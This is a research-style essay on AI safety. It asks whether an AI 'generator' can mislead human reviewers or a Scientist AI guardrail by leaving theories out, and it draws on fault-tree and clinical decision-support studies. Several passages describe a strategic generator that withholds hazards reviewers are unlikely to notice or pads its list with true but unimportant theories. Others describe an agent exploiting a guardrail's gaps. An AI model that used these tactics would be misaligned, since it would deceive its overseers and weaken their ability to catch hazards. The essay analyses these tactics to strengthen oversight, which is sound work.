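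Good reason to suspect a missed scenario doesn't always come from poor detective work. Jellema imagines a lazy detective called to a robbed jewellery shop, where the staff have already caught a suspect. He confesses, the staff show her camera footage of the robbery, and she stops investigating. She is right to assume that she hasn't missed anything. A second detective works hard and with an open mind on a murder with conflicting witnesses and many possible leads. She has a suspect and can't think of a plausible alternative, but she is right to worry that there is one. Jellema therefore considers how good the search was, how well the known scenarios explain the facts, how good the evidence is and how difficult the case is.

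By this standard, two softened seals that neither theory explains are a good enough reason to reject the additive, but a general worry that something else might go wrong is not. Discovering that the generator stopped searching as soon as it had two theories is also a good enough reason.

Jellema's criteria are best suited to honest investigators who overlook things. Jellema discusses concealment mainly in a comparison with missing evidence. If one side suppressed some evidence, that evidence probably favoured the other side, but the court can't infer by how much. A strategic omission could satisfy all four criteria. The search for theories about the additive might look thorough, A and B might fit plentiful records, and the question might seem simple. A court also has a defence lawyer with a strong reason to look for the missing scenario, whereas nobody at the plant has that job unless the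 operator creates it.

### Omissions chosen for the reviewer

A generator that can predict what its reviewers will notice can limit its omissions to theories they won't think of. Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 additives, each with one serious hazard, and the hazards are of ten equally common kinds. The reviewers always notice when a hazard of the first nine kinds is missing, but never notice when one of the tenth kind is. If a generator misses a fifth of the hazards at random, about 20 omissions go unnoticed. If it finds every hazard and deliberately leaves out only those of the tenth kind, 100 do. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find out how often people really notice omissions.

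| | Innocent generator | Strategic generator |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards left out | 200 | 100 |
| Omissions the reviewers catch | 180 | 0 |
| Omissions they miss | 20 | 100 |

The strategic generator omits half as many hazards as the innocent one, but five times as many of its omissions get past the reviewers. Its record looks perfect, while the innocent generator looks careless. A company that picked the generator with fewer caught omissions would therefore pick the more dangerous one.

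The reviewers' knowledge still forces the strategic generator to report the other 900 hazards. The generator can't decide which hazard an additive has, only whether to mention it. If the reviewers learned about the tenth kind of hazard, the generator would have to report those hazards too. Reading the lists more carefully would not help, since the reviewers already understand every theory on them.

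Something similar could happen even if the generator has no goal. If developers train it on reviewers' approvals, they penalize only the omissions that reviewers notice, so training would tend to remove those kinds of omission and leave the rest. Reviewers would catch fewer omissions each month, and the developers could easily mistake this for a sign that the generator's theories were becoming more complete.

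The operator can make reviewers harder to predict by bringing in people from other plants, or by using maintenance records that the generator has never seen. The operator can also keep some reviewers' decisions out of the training data so that the generator can't adapt to them. These measures make it riskier for the generator to omit a hazard that somebody knows about, but not one that is new to everyone.

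## The view that a neutral estimator makes omissions harmless

Reviewers can catch an omission only if they have some guide to what to look for, and a generator may adapt to that guide. The Scientist AI proposal relies mainly on a different safeguard. It aims to make the estimator and its training trustworthy enough that what the generator proposes or leaves out matters little.

### Checking advice from an untrusted source

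Fornasiere and colleagues compare the generator to a powerful but untrusted prover, and the estimator to a limited but trustworthy verifier. The terms come from the theory of proof systems, which studies how a weak computer can safely use advice from a strong one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but if a prover offers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and confirm that 8,051 is not prime. Multiplying would expose wrong factors just as easily, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover.

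Omissions are harder to deal with than false advice. If the prover offers no factors of 8,051, the verifier can't conclude that the number is prime and has to treat the question as open. A guardrail could be similarly cautious and require a proof of safety before every action. Withholding an argument could then only cause the guardrail to block an action. But hardly any real action can be proved safe, so the Scientist AI's guardrail uses an estimated probability of harm instead. When the generator leaves out a hazard, the estimator still produces a probability, which may be too low.

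### What the estimator does with a statement

The cooling-system example assumed a fixed list of theories whose weights had to add up to 100%. The 2026 design is less vulnerable than that, because the average also includes the case in which a statement from the generator is false. For one statement z and a question about harm in context x, the calculation is:

Q(harm | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(harm | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(harm | x, not z)

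Suppose the generator proposes only that the additive is inert. In the original example, the estimator gave this theory a probability of 60%, and the theory implied a 1% chance of a leak. If the theory is false, the additive attacks either the pipes or the seals, and the chance of a leak is 23.75%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 23.75%, or 10.1%, the same as with all three theories on the list. The guardrail blocks the additive even though the generator never mentioned seals.

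This holds for any choice of statements, provided that the estimator's probabilities match the Bayesian posterior exactly, because different statements only divide the same total in different ways. Omissions are therefore harmless with such an estimator.

An imperfect estimator can reach 23.75% only if it has learned that an additive that isn't inert might attack seals, and allows for this without a prompt. If the estimator's own idea of "not inert" has a gap and covers only corrosion, it will put the risk at 2% if the additive isn't inert, and the average will fall to 1.4%.

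That idea depends partly on the generator. During training, the generator proposes statements that might explain the data, and the estimator learns about unobserved facts by assigning probabilities to them (Bengio et al., 2026). If the generator never proposed statements about seals, the estimator would get less practice at judging them. It might still learn about seals from other data, but the generator would have influenced it long before anyone asked about the additive.

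The system also saves computing time by sampling whether each statement is true instead of working through every combination. Suppose the generator proposes theories A and B, and the estimator correctly gives a 15% probability that neither is true. There is about a 20% chance that this case never comes up in ten independent samples, and the estimate would then omit the danger to the seals. With 30 samples, the chance is below 1%. More sampling would fix this kind of omission, but it wouldn't help if the estimator had never learned that seals could be at risk.

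### The rule about other people's claims

The 2026 design takes one decision away from the generator. Requirement 4.6, the rule about claims mentioned earlier, makes the generator propose "x is true" whenever a question involves someone asserting x.

Bengio and colleagues introduced this rule mainly to stop the system from imitating people. Most writing about subjects such as history or psychology comes without verified answers, so an AI trained on it could learn what people tend to say instead of what is true. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio gave the example of someone saying that the Earth is flat. The system has to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat and also look for other explanations of the remark, such as the speaker belonging to a group that believes it.

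One advantage of the rule as a defence against omission is that a program can enforce it. The rule also applies throughout training, so if the training data includes an engineer's claim that additives of this kind damage seals, the estimator has to judge that claim. If the supplier asserts that the additive is safe for every type of joint, the estimator must also consider that this may be false, which comes close to theory C.

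The rule is much weaker when someone later asks about the plant. If the question doesn't mention the engineer's warning or the supplier's assurance, the generator doesn't have to propose either. The rule also doesn't apply to evidence that isn't a claim, such as a maintenance log recording two replacement seals, even though an experienced engineer might connect the replacements to the additive.

### Searching for every plausible theory

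The generator's training should also discourage omissions, by teaching it to propose each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest using methods such as GFlowNets, which train a neural network to produce items in proportion to a score. A theory's score is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, so developers don't need a set of good theories to train on. If the training error were zero for every possible theory, the generator would match the posterior exactly and propose theory C 15% of the time.

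In practice, training measures the error only on theories that the system tries. Suppose it has tried A and B, whose scores are 0.060 and 0.025. It learns to propose A about 71% of the time and B about 29%. These proportions match their scores, so the measured error is zero. Developers will see no error unless the search reaches C, at which point the error would be large and training would start to correct it.

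Bengio and colleagues call this the exploration challenge. Like the searcher with the altimeter, the system can miss a whole region of probable theories. They contrast this with the exploitation challenge, in which the search finds the right region but gets some details wrong. For exploitation errors, they suggest estimating how far off the answer might be and making the guardrail more cautious to match. They offer no such margin for regions the search missed. A system that was unsure how fast the additive corrodes pipes might put the chance of a leak at 1% to 2%, but that range would still leave out any risk from the seals.

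Their partial remedy, supplying all existing human theories, would still leave some searching to do, even for familiar hazards. A chemistry textbook might explain that certain compounds make certain rubbers swell, but theory C is about one additive and the seals in one plant's older joints, so the system would still have to connect the two. When the 2025 paper appeared, researchers had tried the training methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

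### The 2026 safety bound

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous estimator. An estimator is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never giving an answer. At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Setting up a neural network at random, before any training, could produce many different estimators. If we sort these into bands with similar training error, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the probability of a dangerous estimator would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can directly calculate either quantity for a real system.

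The proof is a few lines of algebra. The argument for safety depends mostly on these assumptions:

- **Dangerous estimators are rare.** Causing the harm takes many coordinated errors, or very large ones, which a random network is extremely unlikely to make.
- **Training doesn't favour them.** Nothing in training rewards the estimator for what happens after people use its answers, so dangerous estimators could become more common only by accident.
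- **The starting point is neutral.** Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm.
- **The ideal system is safe.** A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit, even after many separately acceptable answers.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 risky messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't require independence, but the assumption of rarity needs checking because theories may be missing. An estimator that had never learned about one way conversations can harm people would underestimate the risk in every conversation where it mattered. The 10,000 errors would then have a single cause, and together they might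 be almost as likely as the omission itself. Similarly, the paper's appendix allows that dangerous estimators might not be rare if many estimators make the same kind of harmful error and it hardly affects their training error.

The theorem doesn't cover a single accident like the one in the cooling-system example, because one wrong approval would be enough to cause it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power, which would include most innocent omissions. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), excludes one-off honest mistakes, human misuse, and larger agentic systems built on the estimator.

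The theorem also excludes hazards that the data don't reveal, because it defines danger by the posterior rather than by what really happens. If nothing in the data suggested that the additive attacks seals, the posterior could give theory C very little weight. An estimator that matched the posterior perfectly would then approve the additive, and the additive would not count as dangerous under the theorem's definition.

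The bound is more relevant to strategic omissions. In the paper, Q can be either a direct answer or an answer averaged over the generator's statements. If a generator repeatedly omitted hazards and this lowered the averaged estimates of harm, the generator and estimator together could count as a dangerous estimator. But the bound would be reassuring in that case only if the generator, too, were trained without any reward for consequences. This is hard to reconcile with Fornasiere and colleagues' view that the generator need not meet the same safety standards. A less trustworthy generator would be acceptable if the guardrail used only direct answers from an estimator that the generator had not biased in training, or if the estimator were so accurate that the choice of statements hardly mattered.

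### Withholding knowledge without lying

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described an estimator that answers "true" when a probability is close to 1, "false" when it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Its training examples are statements whose truth is certain, such as proved theorems. Bengio claimed that the system might withhold information but would not lie when highly confident. With enough data and computing power, he argued, the worst outcome is that it answers "unknown" to something it could have worked out. A guardrail can handle that by blocking any action whose safety is unknown.

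Whether the additive will cause a leak is not certain in this sense, so Bengio asks about the probability instead. The prior and the data determine whether the statement "the posterior probability of a leak is below 5%" is true. The guardrail would allow the additive only if the estimator confidently answered "true".

With all three theories, the probability is 10.1%, so the correct answer is "false". If the estimator relies on a list with only A and B, it calculates 1.3%, well below 5%, and will probably answer "true" unless it has learned to allow for omissions. Withholding a theory can therefore make the estimator confidently wrong, in which case a rule for handling "unknown" does not apply.

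The 2026 paper's definition of overconfidence covers this case. With a tolerance of 10%, the estimator fails if it gives a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. An answer of 1.3% instead of 10.1% counts as a failure, but only narrowly. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough training, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions the system receives. However, the proof assumes that the estimator's answers approach the posterior on almost all of those questions, which amounts to assuming that serious omissions will disappear. The researchers also accept that after a finite amount of training the system may still be overconfident on a few unusual questions, just as an established scientific theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions. A question about a new additive could easily be one of these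 unusual questions.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would also estimate how far to trust its own answers, and reject questions where they were unreliable. He does not think this estimate needs a formal guarantee, because the safety bound doesn't depend on it. The estimate could still help with omissions. If the system had often been wrong about new chemicals in old equipment, it might learn to distrust its answers on the subject even if it never identified the seals as the problem. It would be less likely to distrust its answers about a kind of hazard that had never caused an error in training.

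### Comparing the direct answer with the average

Comparing the estimator's direct answer with its average answer over the generator's statements might reveal a missing theory. For instance, the estimator could have learned from accident records that plants using similar additives often have leaks, even if the generator proposes no theory to explain why.

| Direct answer | Averaged answer | Possible explanations |
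|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.3% | The generator left out a hazard, or the direct answer is too pessimistic |
| 1.3% | 9% | The generator found a hazard that the direct answer missed, or the average gives it too much weight |
| 1.3% | 1.3% | The additive is safe, or both answers miss the hazard |

A cautious operator could block the additive if either answer was above 5%. This would catch the omission in the first row but also cause more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be less coherent than averaged ones, especially on unfamiliar questions, so many differences between the two answers would not be caused by a missing theory.

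The third row is the bigger problem because the two answers are not independent. The same estimator produces both, and it learned partly from the generator's proposals. Training also penalises inconsistent probabilities, which pushes the two answers together. If training raises the average to 9%, the omission stops mattering. If it lowers the direct answer to 1.3%, the hazard is still missing and there is no longer a gap between the answers to warn of it. Plenty of accident records would make the better outcome more likely, but a rare hazard might leave too few to help.

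One way to preserve the warning is to train a second estimator without the generator's proposals and use it only for comparison. It would probably be less accurate, since the main estimator learns to separate facts from what people say by judging those proposals. But its mistakes would have a different source, so each estimator would be more likely to detect a hazard that the other missed.

### Criticism and replies

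Some critics doubt that a system can learn how the world works from existing data alone. Suppose plants that use the additive have more leaks. The additive might be damaging their seals, or operators might use it mostly in old plants that leak anyway. Records of additive use and leaks alone may not show which explanation is right, but an experiment could.

Bengio replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that the system can learn from records of what people and other machines have done and what happened as a result. If two theories still fit equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over them instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty between theories the system already has, but it helps less with omissions, because people often discover that a theory is missing when an experiment gives an unexpected result. The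 wider plan does allow separate software to propose experiments, which the guardrail checks for safety.

Another criticism is that a clever AI agent could outwit the guardrail. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised this, Bengio agreed that a much less intelligent guardrail would be at risk, though he thought the guardrail would need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. The 2025 paper is stricter and requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. An agent could exploit even an innocent omission. If it had learned about the seals, it might propose the additive because the guardrail was likely to approve it.

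Bengio doesn't expect any guardrail to hold against a completely adversarial agent. His longer-term plan is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. This works only if the guardrail's uncertainty is visible. In the cooling-system example, the guardrail would be confident that the additive was safe, so the training would not steer the agent away from it.

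The mathematical guarantees also won't apply to the first versions. Bengio said they require training a system from scratch, which is expensive, while an early guardrail might be an existing model that has been trained further. He expects such a system to miss some of the theorem's conditions but still improve on current monitors. LawZero plans to test whether its methods make models more honest, partly by training small ones from scratch. To find out whether omissions are harmless, it could also remove an important theory from the generator's proposals, in training and in use, and measure how much the estimator's answer changes.

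## Experiments on whether people notice a missing alternative

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people notice when important possibilities are missing from a list. They remove some possibilities, ask people how likely each remaining one is, and check whether the answers allow for the missing ones. The lists cover everyday problems in plain language, so readers understand every item. Most people still do badly, which suggests that readability alone isn't enough to reveal omissions. People who know the subject do better.

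### A car that won't start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top of the diagram, and branches lead down to its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) used a tree for a car that fails to start. It had seven main branches: a weak battery, a defective starting system, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

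Participants saw a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches, and estimated how many starting failures out of 100 belonged under each branch. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw a version without three of the branches. A car's faults don't depend on the diagram, so the second group should have assigned the failures that the first group put under those three branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of them there.

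| Participants | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the shorter tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches that were still listed. In the first row, the students' figure for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, and their figure for the fuel system rose from 19.3% to 30.9%. Deleting the three branches and rescaling the other four to add up to 100% would give 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for the fuel system and 12.8% for "all other problems". The students' answers were therefore almost the same as if they had treated the shorter list as complete. The estimator makes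 the same mistake in the cooling-system example when theory C is missing.

The students in the second row gave "all other problems" slightly more than the 16.7% that rescaling alone would have produced. But their tree didn't mention the battery, which other students had considered the most common cause.

This was an easier test than reading a generator's list, because the tree had a line for everything it left out and participants had to give that line a probability. Theories A and B come with no such line. The probabilities also don't show directly whether participants noticed a gap, since a student could have realised that the starter motor was missing and still added too little for it.

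The last column also comes from other participants' estimates, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which causes they see, but not that the estimates from people who saw the full tree were accurate. A tree with 20 branches might have led them to put even less under "all other problems". The dependence is the main worry for steering by omission, because it lets whoever writes the list move the reader's estimate.

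### How much expertise helps

The mechanics did clearly better than the students who saw the same shorter tree. They would have given "all other problems" 9.7% if they had only rescaled, and 44.1% if they had fully corrected. They gave it 21.5%, which is about a third of the way from the first figure to the second, compared with about 4% of the way for the students.

In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo also reported the bias among hospitality managers. In the first experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

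Skill with probabilities seems to offer only limited protection against overlooking a missing alternative. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* describes five studies of a closely related bias, in which people's estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up. People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes getting probability estimates from other people, also showed it. A plant operator choosing a reviewer would therefore probably do better with a maintenance engineer than with a statistician.

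The difference between the mechanics and the students would be large enough to change the decision about the additive. Theory C should have a weight of 15%, and a weight of about 6.3% is enough to raise the estimated chance of a leak to the guardrail's threshold. On the shorter tree, the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" was about half of the correct figure, and the first group of students' was about 30% of it. If reviewers underweighted an unlisted theory in the same proportions, those like the mechanics would give it 7.3% and block the additive, while those like the students would give it 4.5% and approve it. This assumes the reviewers know how dangerous the unlisted theory would be. A reviewer who imagined that "something else" was about as harmless as A and B would approve the additive at either weight.

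The mechanics also knew the omitted causes well beforehand, because bad starters and faulty ignitions are part of their ordinary work. Reviewers of an AI's theories may not have this advantage.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA, Heuer (1999) reasonably uses the mechanics' result to warn intelligence analysts about gaps in their evidence. But analysts also have to worry about opponents who hide things deliberately, and the experiment had no such opponent. The researchers chose which branches to remove without trying to find the ones that a particular mechanic would overlook. The two groups of students made different allowances for different missing branches, which suggests that someone who removed the branches a person was likely to overlook could make the bias worse.

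### Why missing causes get too little weight

The remedy depends on why people make this mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and a missing branch doesn't remind them of any.
- **Ambiguity:** Some causes fit under more than one heading. Someone might put a corroded battery cable under "starting system" on the full tree but under "battery" when that branch is missing.
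- **Credibility:** People assume that whoever drew the tree would have included the important causes.

The experimenters varied a cover story to make the tree seem more or less credible. They isolated availability by asking people to come up with causes of the fault, and measured ambiguity by asking people to sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates. Ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the designers of a tree couldn't remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

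A readable format can do more about ambiguity than about any other part of the problem. A reader who moves the battery cable to another heading still includes that cause in their estimate, so they haven't really overlooked it. Precise wording would limit such moves. If theory B covered "slow corrosion of metal pipes" rather than "gradual deterioration", an engineer would be less likely to count damage to rubber seals under it.

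The result for credibility is less encouraging. If misplaced trust isn't what causes the underestimation, warning reviewers that the generator could be withholding theories may do little by itself, because a suspicious reviewer still has to think of the seals. But a cover story in an experiment gives people only a mild reason for suspicion, and reviewers might react more strongly to a generator that had already deceived someone.

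Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in 1994, gives a more exact account. It treats a probability judgment as a comparison between the support that people see for a hypothesis and the support they see for its alternatives:

judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(alternatives)]

People usually see less support for alternatives grouped together as "something else" than for the same alternatives considered separately. Suppose the support for theories A, B and C is 60, 25 and 15. If a reviewer considers all three separately, A gets 60/100, or 60%, of the total support. If B and C are grouped together and count for half as much, A gets 60/(60 + 20), or 75%.

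The discount may differ between alternatives. A reviewer who has often seen corroded pipes but never a damaged seal might give B 80% of its proper support and C only 20%. With only B missing from the list, "something else" would get 20/(60 + 15 + 20), or about 21%, instead of 25%. With only C missing, it would get 3/(60 + 25 + 3), or about 3%, instead of 15%. A generator could therefore mislead this reviewer much more by leaving out C than by leaving out B.

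### Lists that push the estimate down

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes a rival explanation that doesn't depend on memory. People start by giving every listed category an equal share, it suggests, then adjust these shares too little to reflect their beliefs. Removing categories changes the starting shares, and therefore the estimates, even if the reader remembers everything missing. The paper argues that availability and ambiguity can't fully account for the bias it measured.

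Equal shares can't fully explain the fault-tree results either, at least on the simplest version of the idea. "All other problems" and the three removed branches are four of the seven lines on the full tree, so equal shares would give them 57% in total. On the shorter tree, "all other problems" is one of four lines, so complete reliance on equal shares would give it 25%, about 32 points too low. The mechanics' estimates were 23 points too low, which heavy reliance on equal shares could explain. The two groups of students were 33 and 38 points too low, so something else must also have lowered their estimates, and forgetting is the obvious candidate.

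The two explanations make different predictions for the additive. A reviewer who forgets about seals will give "something else" too little weight. A reviewer who starts with equal shares for A, B and "something else" would give "something else" 33%, more than twice the probability theory C should get, so a short list could make this reviewer too cautious.

A generator could avoid this by making the list longer. It might split theory A into five versions that give different reasons why the additive is inert, such as that it is too dilute or that it doesn't react with steel. With B and "something else", the list would have seven lines, and an equal share would be only 14%. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with the car, where people gave a branch more total importance when it was split into two, but adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. Every sentence on the longer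 list could be true and understandable to the reviewer, but the list would still draw attention away from the missing theory.

### Asking readers to add to the list

If missing causes get too little weight because people don't think of them, an obvious correction is to ask readers to add causes to the tree before they estimate anything. The students probably knew enough to do this. Those who saw "starting system" on the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to it, and nobody had to teach them that a starter can break. Some of the students with the shorter tree would surely have written it down if they had spent a minute listing further causes.

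This can help only with causes that the reader already knows, and even then it may not work as intended.

The second experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* concerns one possible reason. People who try to recall causes could base their estimates on the causes they come up with, or on how easily those causes came to mind. A reviewer asked to add ten theories about the additive might quickly think of three and then get stuck. Those three theories are a reason to give "something else" more weight. But the struggle to find a fourth may make it feel as if few are left, and a reviewer who relies on that feeling could become more confident in the generator's list. Asking for two or three additions might therefore work better than asking for ten.

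The feeling isn't worthless, but a few minutes of thought about an unfamiliar chemical is not a sensitive search.

Extending the list can also overcorrect. If people assign more probability to hazards just because they are listed separately, six far-fetched hazards could together get far more weight than they deserve, and the operator might reject a harmless additive. The aim is to weight the unlisted theories accurately, which doesn't always mean giving them more weight.

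### Doctors reading an AI's diagnoses

Several medical AI systems now give doctors a differential diagnosis to review, which is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The most direct test of omission would be to delete the correct diagnosis from some of these lists and count how often doctors supply it themselves. The clinical studies below come close, but none of them runs this test.

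In a systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers the largest dataset, which comes from 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and chose its first suggestion in 60.9%. In the remaining visits, nearly 16%, they chose a diagnosis that was not on the list.

It is harder to say whether the clinicians chose a diagnosis outside the AI's list as often as they should have. They could see the list when they made their choice, so the 84.2% agreement could mean that the lists were good or that the lists influenced them. Whenever independent reviewers agreed on a diagnosis, it was on the AI's list, so those cases contained no omission to catch. The review raises a similar problem with a randomised study of 121 providers diagnosing strep throat. The researchers intended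 the AI's advice to be correct, so the results can't show what happens when it is wrong.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised trial whose main outcome was whether doctors included the correct diagnosis in their own top three. They did so in 105 of 140 simulated consultations with AI (75%) and 78 of 120 without it (65%). After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Doctors left out the correct diagnosis less often when they had the AI's help, which is one reason to use a generator.

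An average improvement could still hide a loss in the cases where the AI misses the diagnosis. The table shows an invented division of the 140 consultations that would produce the same overall rates.

| | Consultations | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's list includes the right diagnosis | 120 | 83 | 102 |
| The AI's list leaves it out | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | **140** | **91 (65%)** | **105 (75%)** |

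In this example, doctors miss five diagnoses they would have made on their own because the AI's list leads them to a different answer. The hospital would still be right to keep using the system, since it gains 19 correct diagnoses and loses five. But those five are the cases relevant to steering by omission, and a generator that chose what to omit could make them more common.

There is better evidence about what doctors do when an AI is plainly wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear infections from photographs of eardrums, with and without suggestions from an AI that didn't exist. Participants were right 63% of the time overall. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. The least experienced physicians, who started with the lowest accuracy, gained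 the most from the support. The most experienced physicians also benefited, and the incorrect suggestions did not mislead them.

This fits the results with mechanics and is good news for expert review, because the most experienced physicians could compare each suggestion with the photograph and reject any that didn't match. An incomplete list might be harder to reject. If it offered two conditions that both looked reasonably like the photograph, the physician would need to remember a third without having seen anything wrong with the first two. The photograph would still help if it showed something that neither condition explained, like the soft seals at the plant.

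## What reviewers can check in theories written by an AI

The experienced physicians in the eardrum study could reject a wrong suggestion because they had a photograph to compare it with. Reviewers can check much of an AI's theory in the same way, by comparing the text with something outside it. They can finish these checks, but the search for theories that the generator left out has no end, and time spent on it leaves less for the other checks.

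### Checks that a reviewer can finish

Take theory B, that the additive slowly corrodes the pipes. A reviewer at the plant could finish each of these checks:

- **Truth of a claim:** If the theory states that the pipes are carbon steel, the plant's drawings will confirm or refute it.
- **Consistency:** The theory can't blame oxygen in the water for the corrosion and also assume that the water contains no oxygen.
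- **Sources:** If the theory cites a corrosion study, the reviewer can find out whether the study exists and supports the claim.
- **Fit to held-out data:** The reviewer can keep last year's pipe measurements from the generator, then compare them with the theory's predictions.
- **Named rivals:** A reviewer who already has a list of known hazards can look for each of them among the theories.

A program could test the predictions of an unreadable theory, but the other checks depend on a theory that the reviewer can follow.

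Lawyers who use AI can also check what it wrote more easily than what it left out. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a legal database, but has to redo the research to find a controlling precedent that the AI missed. The paper contrasts this with searching a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a case, where reviewers can estimate what share they have found because they know how many documents exist. Reviewers of theories about the additive can't make this estimate because nobody knows how many plausible theories exist.

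Even a reviewer with perfect judgement could miss an omission. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, imagine a reviewer who can always tell whether a candidate belongs on a list, but has to name the candidate first. This reviewer would find every wrong entry by going through the list, but would find a missing entry only by thinking of it, and so could never certify that nothing was missing. Knowing the total number of correct entries would help. A reviewer who knew that there were three theories would see that a list of two was incomplete, but would still have to find the third.

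Of the five checks, only the fit to held-out data can point to a missing theory that nobody has named. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that AI systems record anomalies and check whether data simulated from each theory resemble the real data. A failed check is a good reason to look for another theory, but a theory can be missing even when the check passes.

### How review time grows

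Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate five AI-generated hypotheses about their own work. This took 15 minutes on average, or three minutes per hypothesis. Checking a theory takes longer than rating it. Suppose a reviewer also needs five minutes to check each claim and two minutes to compare each pair of theories for conflicts and repetition (both figures are invented). Reviewing n theories with k claims each then takes 3n + 5nk + n(n − 1) minutes.

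| Theories | Claims in each | Reading | Checking claims | Comparing pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 min | 40 min | 2 min | 48 min |
| 10 | 4 | 30 min | 200 min | 90 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 10 | 12 | 30 min | 600 min | 90 min | 12 h |
| 25 | 4 | 75 min | 500 min | 600 min | 19 h 35 min |

Checking claims takes time proportional to the length of the theories, while comparing pairs takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of theories. The last row has as many theories as the pool in *Playing ZendoWorld*.

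None of these totals includes time to look for missing theories. Suppose the reviewer has an eight-hour day, spends the time left after each review on that search, and has a 30% chance each hour of thinking of theory C. A list of two theories leaves about seven hours, which gives a 92% chance of finding C. A list of ten leaves less than three hours, and the chance falls to 61%. The two longest reviews leave no time for the search. A generator could therefore hide C more effectively by adding eight true but unimportant theories to the list.

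The operator could limit the list's length, but an honest generator would then have to leave out more theories. It is probably better to set aside time for the search before the other checks begin.

### What AI-generated hypotheses leave out

The survey by Bao and colleagues was part of a larger comparison between AI and human hypotheses. They extracted the research question, background and hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 language models the question and background, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the paper contained. Of the 6,749 scientists who took the survey, 5,259 provided usable ratings.

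The models rarely proposed substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect people might expect is absent. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did.

Bao and colleagues found this gap by training a program to recognise null hypotheses, running it on the human and AI hypotheses, and comparing the rates. The scientists' ratings did not reveal it. Nobody could have found it by reading one list, because more than 99% of the human lists had no null hypothesis either. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.8% from one of 0.4% would take about 6,000 papers from each source, by a standard sample-size calculation.

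Comparing theories written by people with theories written by models will not reveal a kind of theory that both leave out. The researchers could count null hypotheses because they already had the category in mind and some human authors had proposed them.

If the generator left out the null hypothesis that the additive is inert (theory A), the guardrail would overestimate the risk. But if the plant relied on another chemical to protect its pipes, leaving out the null hypothesis that this chemical has no effect could make the guardrail underestimate the risk.

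The cause of the gap is uncertain. Researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so the models' training data contains fewer null hypotheses. Training models to please users could also contribute, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The authors may have had preliminary results that the models lacked, although the gap remained when the models received the papers' full introductions with the hypotheses removed.

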